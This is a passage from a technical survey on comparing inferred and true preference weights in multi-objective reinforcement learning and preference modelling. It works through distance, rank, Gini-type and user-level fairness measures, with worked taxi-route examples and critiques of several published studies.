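The cosine ranks learned weight vectors correctly when the main concern is wrong predictions and the features vary independently and equally from route to route. KL divergence is more useful when the worst outcome is a system that nearly ignores a minor objective.

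### Dynamic Weight-based Preference Inference

In *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023) use these measures to evaluate Dynamic Weight-based Preference Inference (DWPI), a method for inferring weights from behaviour. They train an agent that can act on any weight vector, run it with many vectors, and record its total reward on each objective. They then train a neural network, with MSE as the loss, to predict the weights from these totals. To prepare the network for imperfect demonstrators, they add wasted time steps to 75% of the training examples.

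They tested DWPI in three small grid worlds, with trained agents as the demonstrators, so they knew the true weights:

- In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, an agent trades travel time against the value of ten treasures.
- In Traffic, it collects items near a road and has five objectives, including speed, obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions.
- In Item Gathering, it has six objectives, one of which concerns the success of a second agent.

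The two baselines repeatedly guess a weight vector, train an agent on it, and compare the agent's rewards with the demonstrator's. The projection method searches from a random start, while MWAL (multiplicative weights apprenticeship learning) updates each weight according to the mismatch in rewards.

In Deep Sea Treasure, each treasure is the best choice for a known range of weights, and Lu and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell in the right range. DWPI was correct for all ten treasures, and they report 80% or 90% accuracy for the baselines. In the other two worlds, they measured MSE, KL divergence and utility error. Utility error is the absolute difference in utility between acting on the learned weights and acting on the true ones. The table gives DWPI's percentage reduction in each error when the demonstrations were optimal.

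| Error | Traffic, against projection | Traffic, against MWAL | Item Gathering, against projection | Item Gathering, against MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 97.7% | 99.8% | 85.9% | 98.1% |
| KL | 90.8% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| Utility | 60.6% | 98.9% | 90.7% | 82.6% |

With flawed demonstrations, the reductions ranged from 72% to almost 100%.

DWPI's advantage is clear, but its percentage improvements depend heavily on the baselines. Lu and colleagues list the weights that each method inferred in Traffic, from which we calculate an average MSE over the four demonstrators of 0.0005 for DWPI, 0.029 for the projection method and 0.27 for MWAL. Equal weights would have scored 0.048. MWAL put nearly all the weight on the number of steps, and its error was more than five times that of equal weights, so a 99.8% improvement on it means little. MSE also favours DWPI, which was trained to minimise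 it, whereas the baselines were designed to match rewards.

The KL figures are harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues replaced every zero with 10⁻⁵ to keep the divergence finite and don't state its direction. For the "always safe" driver in Traffic, the projection method gave collisions a weight of 0.00 instead of the true 0.44. We calculate from the rounded weights that KL(w*‖ŵ) is 4.4 with their replacement value and would be 9.5 with 10⁻¹⁰, while KL(ŵ‖w*) is 0.76. The size of the error therefore depends more on these choices than on the weights the method learned.

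Normalising also hid a difference in Item Gathering. A competitive demonstrator wants the other agent to fail, so the original weight on that agent's success was negative. To avoid negative weights, Lu and colleagues stored the sign in a separate flag. The competitive and cooperative demonstrators therefore have identical weight vectors, and every distance between the vectors is zero, although the demonstrators want opposite outcomes for the other agent.

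A low average error also hid a poor result for the cooperative demonstrator. Its true weight on red items was 0.30, but DWPI inferred 0.07 from its optimal demonstrations. The whole estimate was closer to the true weights of the "generous" demonstrator than to those of the cooperative one. The paper gives the generous demonstrator's weight on red items as 0.00 in the description of the experiment and 0.11 in the results. DWPI's MSE for the generous demonstrator would be about 17 times as large with the full vector from the description as with the one from the results.

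Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) stopped using the distance between weights as a test of accuracy in the journal version of *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that two vectors can be very close and still fall on opposite sides of a boundary where the best behaviour changes. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, a treasure weight of 0.07 sends the agent to the second treasure and 0.08 to the third, so an error of 0.01 can lead it to the wrong treasure. Any weight from 0.51 to 1 sends it to the tenth, so an error of 0.4 within that range is harmless.

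Lu and colleagues kept the range test where they knew these ranges, and DWPI again scored 100%, this time with half the demonstrations imperfect. In the other two worlds, they measured the squared difference between the reward totals that the true and learned weights produced. DWPI's error was 95% lower than the projection method's in Traffic and 75% lower in Item Gathering. Unlike regret, this measure still counts an objective that the user ignores as heavily as one she cares about.

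### Wasserstein distance and ordered answers

None of the measures so far takes account of whether two objectives are similar. The Wasserstein distance does. It treats one vector as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn them into the other, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance it travels. For K categories in a row, one step apart, it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

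$$W_1(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{i\le k}(p_i-q_i)\right|$$

The Wasserstein distance is useful when the categories have an order, as the answers to many survey questions do. Suppose 40% of a group strongly agree with a statement, and 20% choose each of "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree". One model predicts (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and another predicts (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). L1, L2, KL, JS and the cosine give the two models equal scores. But the first prediction misplaces a tenth of the group by one step and the second misplaces a tenth by three steps, so their Wasserstein distances are 0.1 and 0.3.

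For this reason Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, prefer Wasserstein for ordered answers. They train language models to predict how different groups answer survey questions, without pooling the groups' data. The vectors they compare are therefore probabilities of answers, not weights over objectives, and the target for each group is itself another model's prediction. They turn each measure into a reward for which higher is better:

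$$r_{\text{Was}} = 1-\frac{W_1}{K-1}, \qquad r_{\text{JS}} = 1-\mathrm{JS}, \qquad r_{\cos} = \frac{1+\cos}{2}$$

In the example, the Wasserstein rewards are 0.967 and 0.900. The paper uses Wasserstein as its main measure for OpinionQA, a survey of Americans in which most answer options form a scale. For GlobalQA, an international collection in which most answer options have no order, it uses JS, which it describes as a stable alternative to KL because JS is bounded and symmetric.

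They also use the cosine, which ignores magnitude, to check whether a model has the relative support for the options right even if its numbers are on the wrong scale. This check adds less here than it would for raw preference weights, because valid answer probabilities already sum to 1. The reward also never falls below 0.5, even for a model that puts all its probability on an answer nobody chose, because two non-negative vectors can't have a negative cosine.

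In their results too, the choice of measure changed which method scored higher, though the margins were small. For two of the three models they trained on OpinionQA with the Wasserstein reward, their method had a higher average Wasserstein score than plain averaging across groups (0.872 against 0.860 for one model and 0.872 against 0.859 for the other) but a lower cosine score (0.871 against 0.876 and 0.872 against 0.877).

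Safety, speed and comfort have no such order, and an arbitrary one can decide which estimate scores as closer. A takes its extra safety weight from comfort, while the estimate (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) takes it from speed. If the company lists the objectives as safety, speed, comfort, A is at a distance of 0.2 from the true weights and the other estimate is at 0.1. If it lists them as safety, comfort, speed, the two distances swap. Setting every pair of objectives one step apart removes the dependence on order, but then the Wasserstein distance is just half the L1 distance.

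A researcher could instead base the distances on how similar the objectives are. Two of the scores in Bai and colleagues' experiment were models of general human preference, so she could reasonably penalise a shift of weight between them less than a shift from either to colourfulness. She would then have to justify the distances as well as the weights.

### Rank order

Sometimes only the order of the weights matters, for example when an app tells the passenger that safety is her top priority. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of objectives that the two vectors put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two vectors' ranks. Both range from −1 to 1, work with negative weights and don't depend on the vectors' magnitudes.

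Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ detect only swapped priorities. A and Z both score a perfect 1, although Z gives comfort no weight. The estimate (0.5, 0.24, 0.26) is closer to w* than A or B on every measure in the earlier table, but it swaps speed and comfort, so its τ is only 0.33 and its ρ is 0.5. When two true weights are nearly equal, a tiny error can swap them and lower both scores.

Ties also need care. B gives speed and comfort equal weight, so its τ is 0.67, or 0.82 with the usual correction for ties. U, the natural baseline, gives all three equal weight, which leaves both Spearman's ρ and the corrected τ undefined.

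With few objectives, τ can take only a few values. Three untied weights allow four: 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. A random order matches the true one one time in six with three objectives and one time in 24 with four, so a single perfect score is weak evidence that the method learned the order. Averaging τ over many simulated users helps, because random orders average zero.

Srewa and colleagues score rankings of answers with a Borda reward, which they consider more informative than an exact match and more stable than Kendall's τ when there are few options. The reward gives credit only for items in exactly the right position, with the most for first place. With three items, the credits are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Swapping the top two leaves only the last item in place and scores 0.17. Reversing the whole order leaves the middle item in place and scores 0.33, so the worst possible ranking scores higher than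 one with a single mistake. Kendall's τ gives 0.33 for the swap and −1 for the reversal.

Finally, the order of the weights depends on the units of the features. The passenger in a hurry, with weights of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), puts speed above safety, and her τ with the first passenger is 0.33. If the company scores safety out of 100 and divides the safety weights by ten to compensate, both passengers' weights rank speed first, then comfort, then safety, and τ rises to 1. Neither passenger's ranking of the routes has changed, so a correlation between those rankings would stay the same.

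## Gini-type measures of how weight is spread over objectives

Two people can rank their objectives in the same order and still want very different things. One taxi passenger may put safety slightly above speed and comfort, while another cares about almost nothing except safety. Rank correlation can't distinguish between them, but measures of inequality, which economists developed for incomes, can. Applied to preference weights, these measures show only whether the learner recovered how concentrated or balanced the person's priorities are.

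### The Gini coefficient of a weight vector

The Gini coefficient adds up the gaps between all pairs of weights, then divides by the number of objectives times the total weight:

$$G(w) = \frac{\sum_{i<j}|w_i-w_j|}{n\sum_i w_i}$$

For the passenger's true weights w*, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gaps between pairs of weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so G is 0.6/3 = 0.200. G is 0 when all weights are equal. Its maximum, (n−1)/n, occurs when one objective has all the weight, and is 0.667 for three objectives and 0.8 for five.

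Estimate A, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), has a coefficient of 0.333, and estimate B, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), has one of 0.067. A exaggerates the differences between the passenger's priorities and B understates them, but L2 distance is the same for both, so it can't distinguish the two errors. A company that used A would give up too much comfort for safety, while one that used B would treat her as if she cared almost equally about all three objectives.

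The useful score is the difference G(ŵ) − G(w*), which is +0.133 for A and −0.133 for B. These errors cancel when averaged over users, so the average absolute difference is worth reporting too. A small positive difference can come from noise alone. When a person's true weights are equal, any error raises the coefficient, because 0 is its minimum. More generally, G is convex on the simplex, so estimates that are right on average have an average coefficient at least as high as the true one.

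The coefficient depends on how the company defines its objectives. If it splits comfort into quietness and smoothness, each with a weight of 0.1, the passenger's true coefficient rises from 0.2 to 0.35 although her preferences haven't changed. If it scores safety out of 100 and rescales the weights to match, her coefficient becomes 0.303. The uniform guess U, rescaled the same way, has a coefficient of 0.286 and looks almost right. Negative weights are again a problem, because the formula divides by the sum of the weights. Taking absolute values avoids this but hides whether the person likes or dislikes a feature.

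### The generalized Gini index

The generalized Gini index sorts the weights from smallest to largest, multiplies them by decreasing coefficients c, and adds the results:

$$\mathrm{GGI}_c(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, w_{(i)}, \qquad w_{(1)}\le\dots\le w_{(n)}, \qquad c_1>\dots>c_n>0$$

With coefficients of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the passenger's true weights score 0.2 + 0.3/2 + 0.5/4 = 0.475. The smallest weight gets the largest coefficient, so among vectors with the same sum, more even ones score higher, which is the opposite of how the Gini coefficient behaves.

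| Vector | Gini coefficient | Generalized Gini index | Cosine with w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.200 | 0.475 | 1.000 |
| A (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.981 |
| B (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.067 | 0.550 | 0.974 |
| U (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.000 | 0.583 | 0.937 |
| Reordered (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.200 | 0.475 | 0.763 |

The ordinary Gini coefficient, G, is a special case of this index with the scale reversed. For three objectives, with coefficients of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the index of w* is 0.267. Dividing this by the average weight, 1/3, gives 0.8, which is 1 − G.

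The choice of coefficients affects some comparisons but not others. The running totals of the sorted weights are (0.2, 0.5, 1) for w*, (0.1, 0.4, 1) for A and (0.3, 0.6, 1) for B. B's totals are never below those of w*, and A's are never above them, so every set of decreasing coefficients ranks B as the most balanced and A as the least. Economists call this relation between running totals Lorenz dominance. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* uses it to pick out policies that spread rewards fairly.

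The vector (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) has no such relation to w*, because its first total is lower and its second is higher. Its Gini coefficient is also 0.200. With coefficients of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, it scores 0.463 and looks less balanced than w*. With coefficients of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, it scores 0.555 and looks more balanced than w*, which scores 0.520.

### Which objective has the weight?

The main limit of both measures is that they ignore which objective gets which weight, as the last row of the table shows. The vector (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) is exactly as concentrated as the passenger's weights, but it makes comfort her top priority and safety her lowest. Its cosine is 0.763, so under the θ/π formula it would mispredict 22% of her choices, about twice as many as U would.

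*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that sorting the components makes the generalized Gini index symmetric, so it favours no objective over another. This is useful when the components are people's incomes and fairness demands equal treatment. It is a problem when they are preference weights, because the score is the same whichever objective has the largest weight.

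A researcher therefore also needs a directional measure, such as the cosine. The cosine distinguishes A from the reordered vector, while the Gini difference shows that one of A and B is too concentrated and the other too even, although their cosines are nearly equal.

### An index made for fair outcomes

The generalized Gini index comes from welfare economics, where the sorted numbers are the benefits people receive. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, later applied it to returns, the total rewards an agent earns on each objective. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it to meet three requirements. Efficiency means no objective could do better without another doing worse. Impartiality means treating equals equally. Equity means satisfying the Pigou–Dalton principle. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019)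 explains this principle in terms of a payment from a richer person to a poorer one that doesn't reverse their ranking, which a fair welfare function should favour.

B is the result of applying a Pigou–Dalton transfer to the passenger's true weights. The transfer moves a tenth from safety, the largest weight, to comfort, the smallest, and leaves safety ahead of comfort. B therefore scores higher than w* on the index, and U scores highest of all. Balance is desirable in outcomes, but recovered weights should be only as balanced as the person's own. A learner that maximised the balance of its recovered weights would report that everyone cares equally about every objective.

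Papers also differ on whether a higher score is better. *Multi-objective Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) studies costs, such as the wear on each cell of a battery. It sorts them from largest to smallest, so the worst-affected cell counts most and a lower index is better. With this definition and the same coefficients as before, w* scores 0.700, A 0.775 and B 0.625, so a higher score now means more concentration. The paper recovers the ordinary Gini coefficient as one minus the ratio of the index to the average, but this formula fits an ascending sort. With the paper's descending sort it gives −0.2 for w*, and one has to be subtracted from the ratio instead. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* uses the name "Generalized Gini Index" for a welfare function of payoffs, where higher is better, so readers can't tell from the name alone how to interpret a score.

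### Learning from a teacher who wants balance

*Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2023) builds the generalized Gini index into its preference model. Its method, FPbRL, estimates a separate reward for each objective. It then uses the Bradley–Terry model to compare two stretches of behaviour by the index of their total rewards across objectives, with coefficients of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The usual model compares a single total reward for each stretch.

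In the taxi example, a chooser who wants balance takes the motorway, although the passenger's own weights favour the back road. The back road scores 9 for safety, 4 for speed and 6 for comfort, so its index is 4 + 6/2 + 9/4 = 9.25. The motorway scores 6, 8 and 5, so its index is 5 + 6/2 + 8/4 = 10. The full coefficient of 1 goes to the lowest score, which is speed on the back road and comfort on the motorway. Because the coefficients are assigned by rank rather than by objective, this chooser has no fixed w* against which to score a learned vector.

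Siddique and colleagues tested FPbRL with synthetic preferences. In one task, an agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, by introducing otters, controlling their numbers or preventing poaching. They compared FPbRL with ordinary preference-based learning and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, running each trained agent 100 times. FPbRL had the highest welfare score, which is unsurprising because only FPbRL was trained to maximise it. It also had the lowest coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) between the two species' densities, which is better evidence of balance because FPbRL doesn't optimise this quantity directly. The journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), adds short-sighted and error-prone synthetic teachers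 and reports that the policies remain efficient and impartial.

A system that serves several people can need two kinds of weights. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated teacher a profile of weights over the objectives and uses a second set of weights to trade the teachers off against each other. A company might reasonably want the second set to be even, but evening out a teacher's own profile would misrepresent what that teacher wants.

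Fair outcomes and recovered weights should also be averaged differently. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fair agent should average its returns first and then apply the welfare function. A taxi that alternates between safe, slow rides and fast, risky ones can then count as balanced.

Averaging recovered weights across runs before computing the Gini coefficient can hide errors. Suppose a learner returns (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in one run and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) in another. Each has a Gini coefficient of 0.467, but the coefficient of their average, (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), is only 0.233. A researcher who wants to know whether the learner exaggerates how unequal the weights are should compute the coefficient for each run and then average the coefficients.

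### Weight prediction in *Promptable Behaviors*

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, apply a Gini index to the weights themselves. They trained a simulated robot to look for objects in houses and to adjust its behaviour to any weights over five objectives: time efficiency, path efficiency, exploring the house, inspecting objects, and safety. They then tried to infer the weights from three kinds of human input, for five scenarios such as a midnight search that mustn't wake a child:

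- From a demonstration, they found the weights under which the robot would most probably have taken the same actions, starting the search from several vectors and averaging the results.
- From comparisons, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to choices between two trajectories. In a variant, people compared two groups of trajectories, and each answer ruled out part of the weight space.
- From a written instruction, ChatGPT proposed the weights, with or without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

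Hwang and colleagues scored the predictions by their cosine similarity to weights that human experts had designed for each scenario. The experts' weights are a reasonable reference for an assigned scenario, but they may not match what the people who gave the demonstrations and comparisons would have wanted. Hwang and colleagues also report a "generalized Gini index" to measure how peaked the predictions were.

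| Input | Number of inputs | Cosine | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.707 | 0.347 |
| Choices between two trajectories | 50 | 0.358 | 0.800 |
| Choices between two trajectories | 500 | 0.897 | 0.800 |
| Choices between groups of two | 25 | 0.935 | 0.657 |
| Choices between groups of five | 10 | 0.862 | 0.641 |
| Instruction, ChatGPT alone | 1 | 0.530 | 0.388 |
| Instruction, ChatGPT with reasoning | 1 | 0.614 | 0.391 |
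| Instruction, ChatGPT with examples and reasoning | 1 | 0.482 | 0.347 |

Group comparisons did best. Twenty-five choices between groups of two, using 100 trajectories in total, gave a higher cosine similarity than 500 choices between single trajectories, which used 1,000. In the human study in the conference version of *Promptable Behaviors* (2024), the five participants also most often preferred the behaviour produced using group comparisons.

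In this paper a higher Gini index means more concentrated weights, the reverse of the ascending definition. Hwang and colleagues give no formula, but they cite Busa-Fekete and colleagues, whose descending version also rises as weights become more concentrated. Hwang and colleagues appear to have computed the ordinary Gini coefficient, because its maximum for five objectives is 0.8, the value they report for every fit to ordinary comparisons, from 10 choices to 500. If so, each of those fits put all the weight on one objective.

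As in the reordering example, the index in the real data stayed the same, at 0.800, while the cosine rose from 0.358 to 0.897. If an expert's weights are (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), putting all the weight on the expert's top objective gives a cosine of 0.95, and putting it all on any other gives 0.16. The cosine may have risen only because more answers helped the learner pick the top objective more often.

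The fitting method could explain why the weights were so extreme. Hwang and colleagues require them to be non-negative and sum to 1 throughout the fit. Let Δ be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. When the differences in reward are small, the log-likelihood of N choices is nearly a straight-line function of the weights:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp(-w\cdot\Delta_i)} \;\approx\; -N\log 2 + \tfrac12\, w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

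On the simplex, a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, so all the weight goes to the objective with the largest total difference. Suppose the taxi passenger never errs and the features vary independently and equally. The total difference then points along (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and with small enough rewards the best fit is (1, 0, 0). Even with plenty of accurate data, the learned weights would have a Gini coefficient of 0.667 instead of 0.200. Fitting the weights without constraining their length, and dividing by their sum only afterwards, avoids this.

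Hwang and colleagues found no direct correlation between peakedness and the cosine, and none should be expected, because the index describes only the predicted weights. Readers can judge its value only by comparing it with the same index for the experts' weights, which the paper doesn't report. The heading of the full results table marks higher values as better, but they would be better only if the experts' weights were more concentrated than the predictions.

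The six expert answers used as examples in ChatGPT's prompt give a rough idea of how concentrated the true weights were. Five have a Gini coefficient of 0.40 and the sixth has 0.56. If the experts' weights for the test scenarios were similarly concentrated, the comparison methods exaggerated people's priorities, even where the cosine was high. Demonstrations and ChatGPT would then have come much closer to the right concentration. ChatGPT's figures partly reflect its instructions, though, because it was told that the weights should be "spiked". Averaging over several starting points would also have flattened the weights from demonstrations.

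As a baseline for the cosine, equal weights have cosines of 0.66 to 0.77 with the same examples. On that assumption, a single demonstration did about as well as guessing equal weights, and all four versions of the ChatGPT prompt did worse. ChatGPT would then have got the spread of the weights roughly right but put too much weight on the wrong objectives.

### When the weights encode fairness

In one setting, the correct weights do follow from a fairness goal. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent from a fixed dataset to maximise a welfare function of its returns, such as Nash social welfare, the sum of their logarithms. It adjusts a weight for each objective as it learns. For Nash welfare, the best weight is one divided by the return on that objective, so objectives with low returns get more weight.

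In a small example with two actions, one earns 1 on the first objective and 4 on the second, and the other earns 3 and 1. Nash welfare is highest when the agent takes the first action 58% of the time, which gives average returns of 1.83 and 2.75. The corresponding weights are 0.545 and 0.364, or 0.6 and 0.4 after dividing by their sum.

Equal weights would favour the first action every time, giving returns of 1 and 4 and raising the Gini coefficient of the returns from 0.1 to 0.3. Swapping the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 would give the same unequal returns, although the Gini coefficient of the weights would stay at 0.1. The evenness of the weights therefore doesn't measure fairness, even when fairness is the aim.

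The right weights aren't always enough either. With 0.6 and 0.4, the two actions have the same weighted total, so an agent that maximises it could take either one every time. FairDICE adds a penalty for departing from the behaviour in the dataset. Kim and colleagues prove that with this penalty, an agent trained with the best weights held fixed learns the same policy as one that maximises welfare directly.

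They checked this on randomly generated decision problems by multiplying each of the best weights by one plus Gaussian noise, then training with the resulting weights held fixed. Nash welfare was highest without noise and fell as the weights moved further from their best values. The correct weights are known here, so distance from them matters, but the loss of welfare is measured from the agent's returns. The test also can't separate errors in the ratios between the weights from errors in the length of the weight vector, because independent noise on each weight changes both. Length matters because doubling every weight has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty.

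## Fairness measures of how error is spread over users

Suppose the taxi company has 100 passengers and uses the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for all of them. These are the true weights of 90 passengers, but the other ten have the opposite priorities, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The average cosine is 0.976, and under the θ/π formula the company mispredicts 2.2% of all choices. It mispredicts none of the majority's choices and 22% of the minority's. A model that mispredicted 2.2% of every passenger's choices would have the same average error.

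To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to score each user separately and then describe how the scores vary. The Gini coefficient, which shows how unevenly one person weighs her objectives, can also show how unevenly a model's errors fall on many people. (A win rate pooled over all users can hide a badly served minority just as average error does.)

### Inequality measures for users

Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, adapt several measures of income inequality to preference models. They start from user-level error, E_u, which is the model's average loss on the comparisons that user u made. The loss can be a squared error, a cross-entropy, or simply 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. In a simulation with known true weights, any distance between ŵ and w* could serve instead. With N users and a mean error of Ē, the main measures are

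$$E_{\max}=\max_u E_u, \qquad \text{gap}=\max_u E_u-\min_u E_u, \qquad G=\frac{\sum_{u,v}|E_u-E_v|}{2N^2\bar E}$$

$$A_1=1-\frac{\left(\prod_u E_u\right)^{1/N}}{\bar E}, \qquad A_\infty=1-\frac{\min_u E_u}{\bar E}, \qquad K_\alpha=\frac{\text{sum of the highest }\alpha\%\text{ of errors}}{\text{sum of the lowest }\alpha\%\text{ of errors}}$$

E_max is the error of the worst-served user, and the maximal gap is the difference between that error and the best-served user's. G is the Gini coefficient, computed over users instead of objectives. The Atkinson index, A, has a parameter ε that sets how sensitive it is to low values. At ε = 1 it compares the mean with the geometric mean, and at ε = ∞ it compares the mean with the minimum. The Kuznets ratio, K, compares the two ends of the distribution. When all users have the same error, K is 1 and the maximal gap, G and A are 0.

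The table works these out for three passengers with errors of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, and again for the matching accuracies.

| Measure | Errors (0.05, 0.05, 0.20) | Accuracies (0.95, 0.95, 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Worst-served user | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Maximal gap | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.333 | 0.037 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0.206 | 0.003 |
| Atkinson index, ε = ∞ | 0.500 | 0.111 |
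| Kuznets ratio, highest third to lowest | 4.00 | 1.19 |

The Gini coefficient is nine times as large for errors as for accuracies, although both columns describe the same predictions. The gaps between users are the same in both columns, but the coefficient divides them by the mean, which is 0.1 for errors and 0.9 for accuracies. The two coefficients can also move in opposite directions. If a better model cuts the errors to 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10, the Gini coefficient of the errors rises to 0.5, while that of the accuracies falls to 0.021. A reported Gini coefficient therefore needs to come with a statement of whether it was computed from errors or accuracies.

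The Atkinson index also emphasizes the wrong users when applied to errors. Economists designed it for incomes, where low values belong to the poor, but low errors belong to well-served users. At ε = ∞, the errors (0.05, 0.10, 0.15) again score 0.5, although the worst-served passenger is better off than before. A single user with no errors pushes the index to its maximum of 1. Applying the index to accuracies instead puts the emphasis back on badly served users.

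Some inequality would remain even if the learner recovered everyone's weights exactly, because people differ in how consistently they choose. The first passenger goes against her own preference for the back road 38% of the time if β = 1 but almost never if β = 10, so two passengers who differed only in this way would have very different errors even with perfect weights. In a simulation, a researcher can subtract the error that remains when the true weights are used.

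### Street views, jokes and levelling down

Gowaikar and colleagues tested the measures on two datasets. One of them, AI-EDI-Space, holds 19,990 comparisons of street views in Montreal by 22 people from diverse backgrounds, who used scores from −1 to 1 to judge the images on 35 criteria, such as how oppressive or welcoming a place looked. Inequality was higher on the criteria that the model predicted best overall. In every version of the model, the Kuznets ratio, which divides the accuracy for the top fifth of users by that for the bottom fifth, was about 1.4. The model tended to be more accurate for people who gave cautious scores near zero, so some of the inequality may reflect how people used the scale rather than how unusual their tastes were.

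The second dataset, Jester, contains ratings of 100 jokes. Gowaikar and colleagues selected 1,000 people who had rated every joke and whose ratings differed widely. Their model takes only the joke as input, so it can't adapt its predictions to the person, and its errors are bound to be larger for people with an unusual sense of humour. The researchers compared three ways of rescaling people's ratings before training. Two of them, normalisation and min–max scaling, rescale each person's ratings separately, while the third, Mehestan scaling, uses everyone's ratings.

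| Scaling | Mean squared error | Maximal gap | Gini coefficient of errors | Kuznets ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 0.266 | 0.76 | 0.143 | 4.81 |
| Min–max | 0.261 | 0.78 | 0.143 | 4.84 |
| Mehestan | 0.886 | 2.19 | 0.102 | 2.81 |

Gowaikar and colleagues suggest that Mehestan scaling may contribute to greater fairness, because its Gini coefficient and Kuznets ratio are lower. But its mean error is more than three times as high. The means and the Kuznets ratios imply that the best-served fifth of users had an average error of at least 0.36 with Mehestan scaling and at most 0.15 with normalisation. On these figures, even the luckiest users did worse. Mehestan scaling may also have stretched the ratings, which would raise squared errors without making the predictions any worse. (The Gini coefficients themselves look too low, since a Kuznets ratio of 4.81 requires at least 0.15,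 but they rank Mehestan scaling as the Kuznets ratio does.)

If the three passengers' errors change from (0.05, 0.05, 0.20) to (0.20, 0.20, 0.20), every inequality measure reaches its best value, although two passengers are worse off and nobody is better off. Philosophers call the general problem the levelling-down objection to equality.

The usual reply is to report the mean error and the worst-served user's error as well. In this example the mean error doubles and the worst error stays at 0.20, so the change clearly helps nobody. Gowaikar and colleagues connect worst-user error with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off. A welfare function also avoids the objection because it rises whenever anyone's accuracy does. The generalized Gini index of the accuracies, with coefficients of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, falls from 1.51 to 1.40 when everyone drops to 0.80.

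The worst user's error also helps to identify trade-offs between average error and error for individual users. As the Jester model trained, its average error fell, but the Gini coefficient and the worst user's error both rose. The Gini coefficient alone couldn't show that some users became worse off in absolute terms.

All these measures require a record of who gave each answer. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that several well-known preference datasets, including WebGPT and ImageReward, don't have one.

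### People with rare preferences

Personalised models can learn different weights for different people, but Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found that these models can still serve people with rare preferences much worse than others. One of their tests used PersonalLLM and simulated 100 users with weights over ten existing reward models, drawn so that nearly all of each user's weight fell on one model. A user's support rate is the average share of other users who agree with her choices, and the 15 users with the lowest rates formed the minority.

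The PAFO method trains a model on all users' data, then fine-tunes a copy on the minority's data. A final model learns to reproduce the first model's judgements for majority users and the copy's for minority users. After training, the final model doesn't require group labels. The table compares PAFO with a single reward model for everyone, with P-RLHF (the personalised method PAFO builds on) and with a version that gives minority examples more weight in training. The reported accuracies and their Gini coefficients determine the last column.

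| Method | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Gini of accuracies | Gini of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 0.102 | 0.506 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 0.078 | 0.498 |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 0.074 | 0.525 |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 0.070 | 0.549 |

PAFO had the highest accuracy for both groups. It looks the fairest of the four by the Gini coefficient of accuracies, which Zhao and colleagues report, but the least fair by the Gini coefficient of errors.

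Chance accounts for much of the inequality, because each user had only 20 test questions. If every user had a true accuracy of 88.65%, PAFO's average, chance alone would produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.04 for accuracies and 0.34 for errors. PAFO's lead over reweighting is also uncertain, because it correctly predicted 225 of the minority's 300 test answers, while reweighting predicted 220.

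Worst-user error is even more sensitive to small samples. If 100 users all have a true error of 10% and each answers 20 questions, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one will have a measured error of 30% or more. A study with many users and few questions each should therefore report the values its measures would take if every user had the same true error.

Zhao and colleagues also report the slope of a line relating each user's accuracy to her support rate, the share of the population that would support her choices. The slope was 0.77 for the single model and 0.42 for PAFO, so a support rate ten percentage points higher is associated with accuracy about eight points higher under the single model and four points higher under PAFO. Unlike the Gini coefficient, the slope shows whether the people with high errors are the ones with rare preferences.

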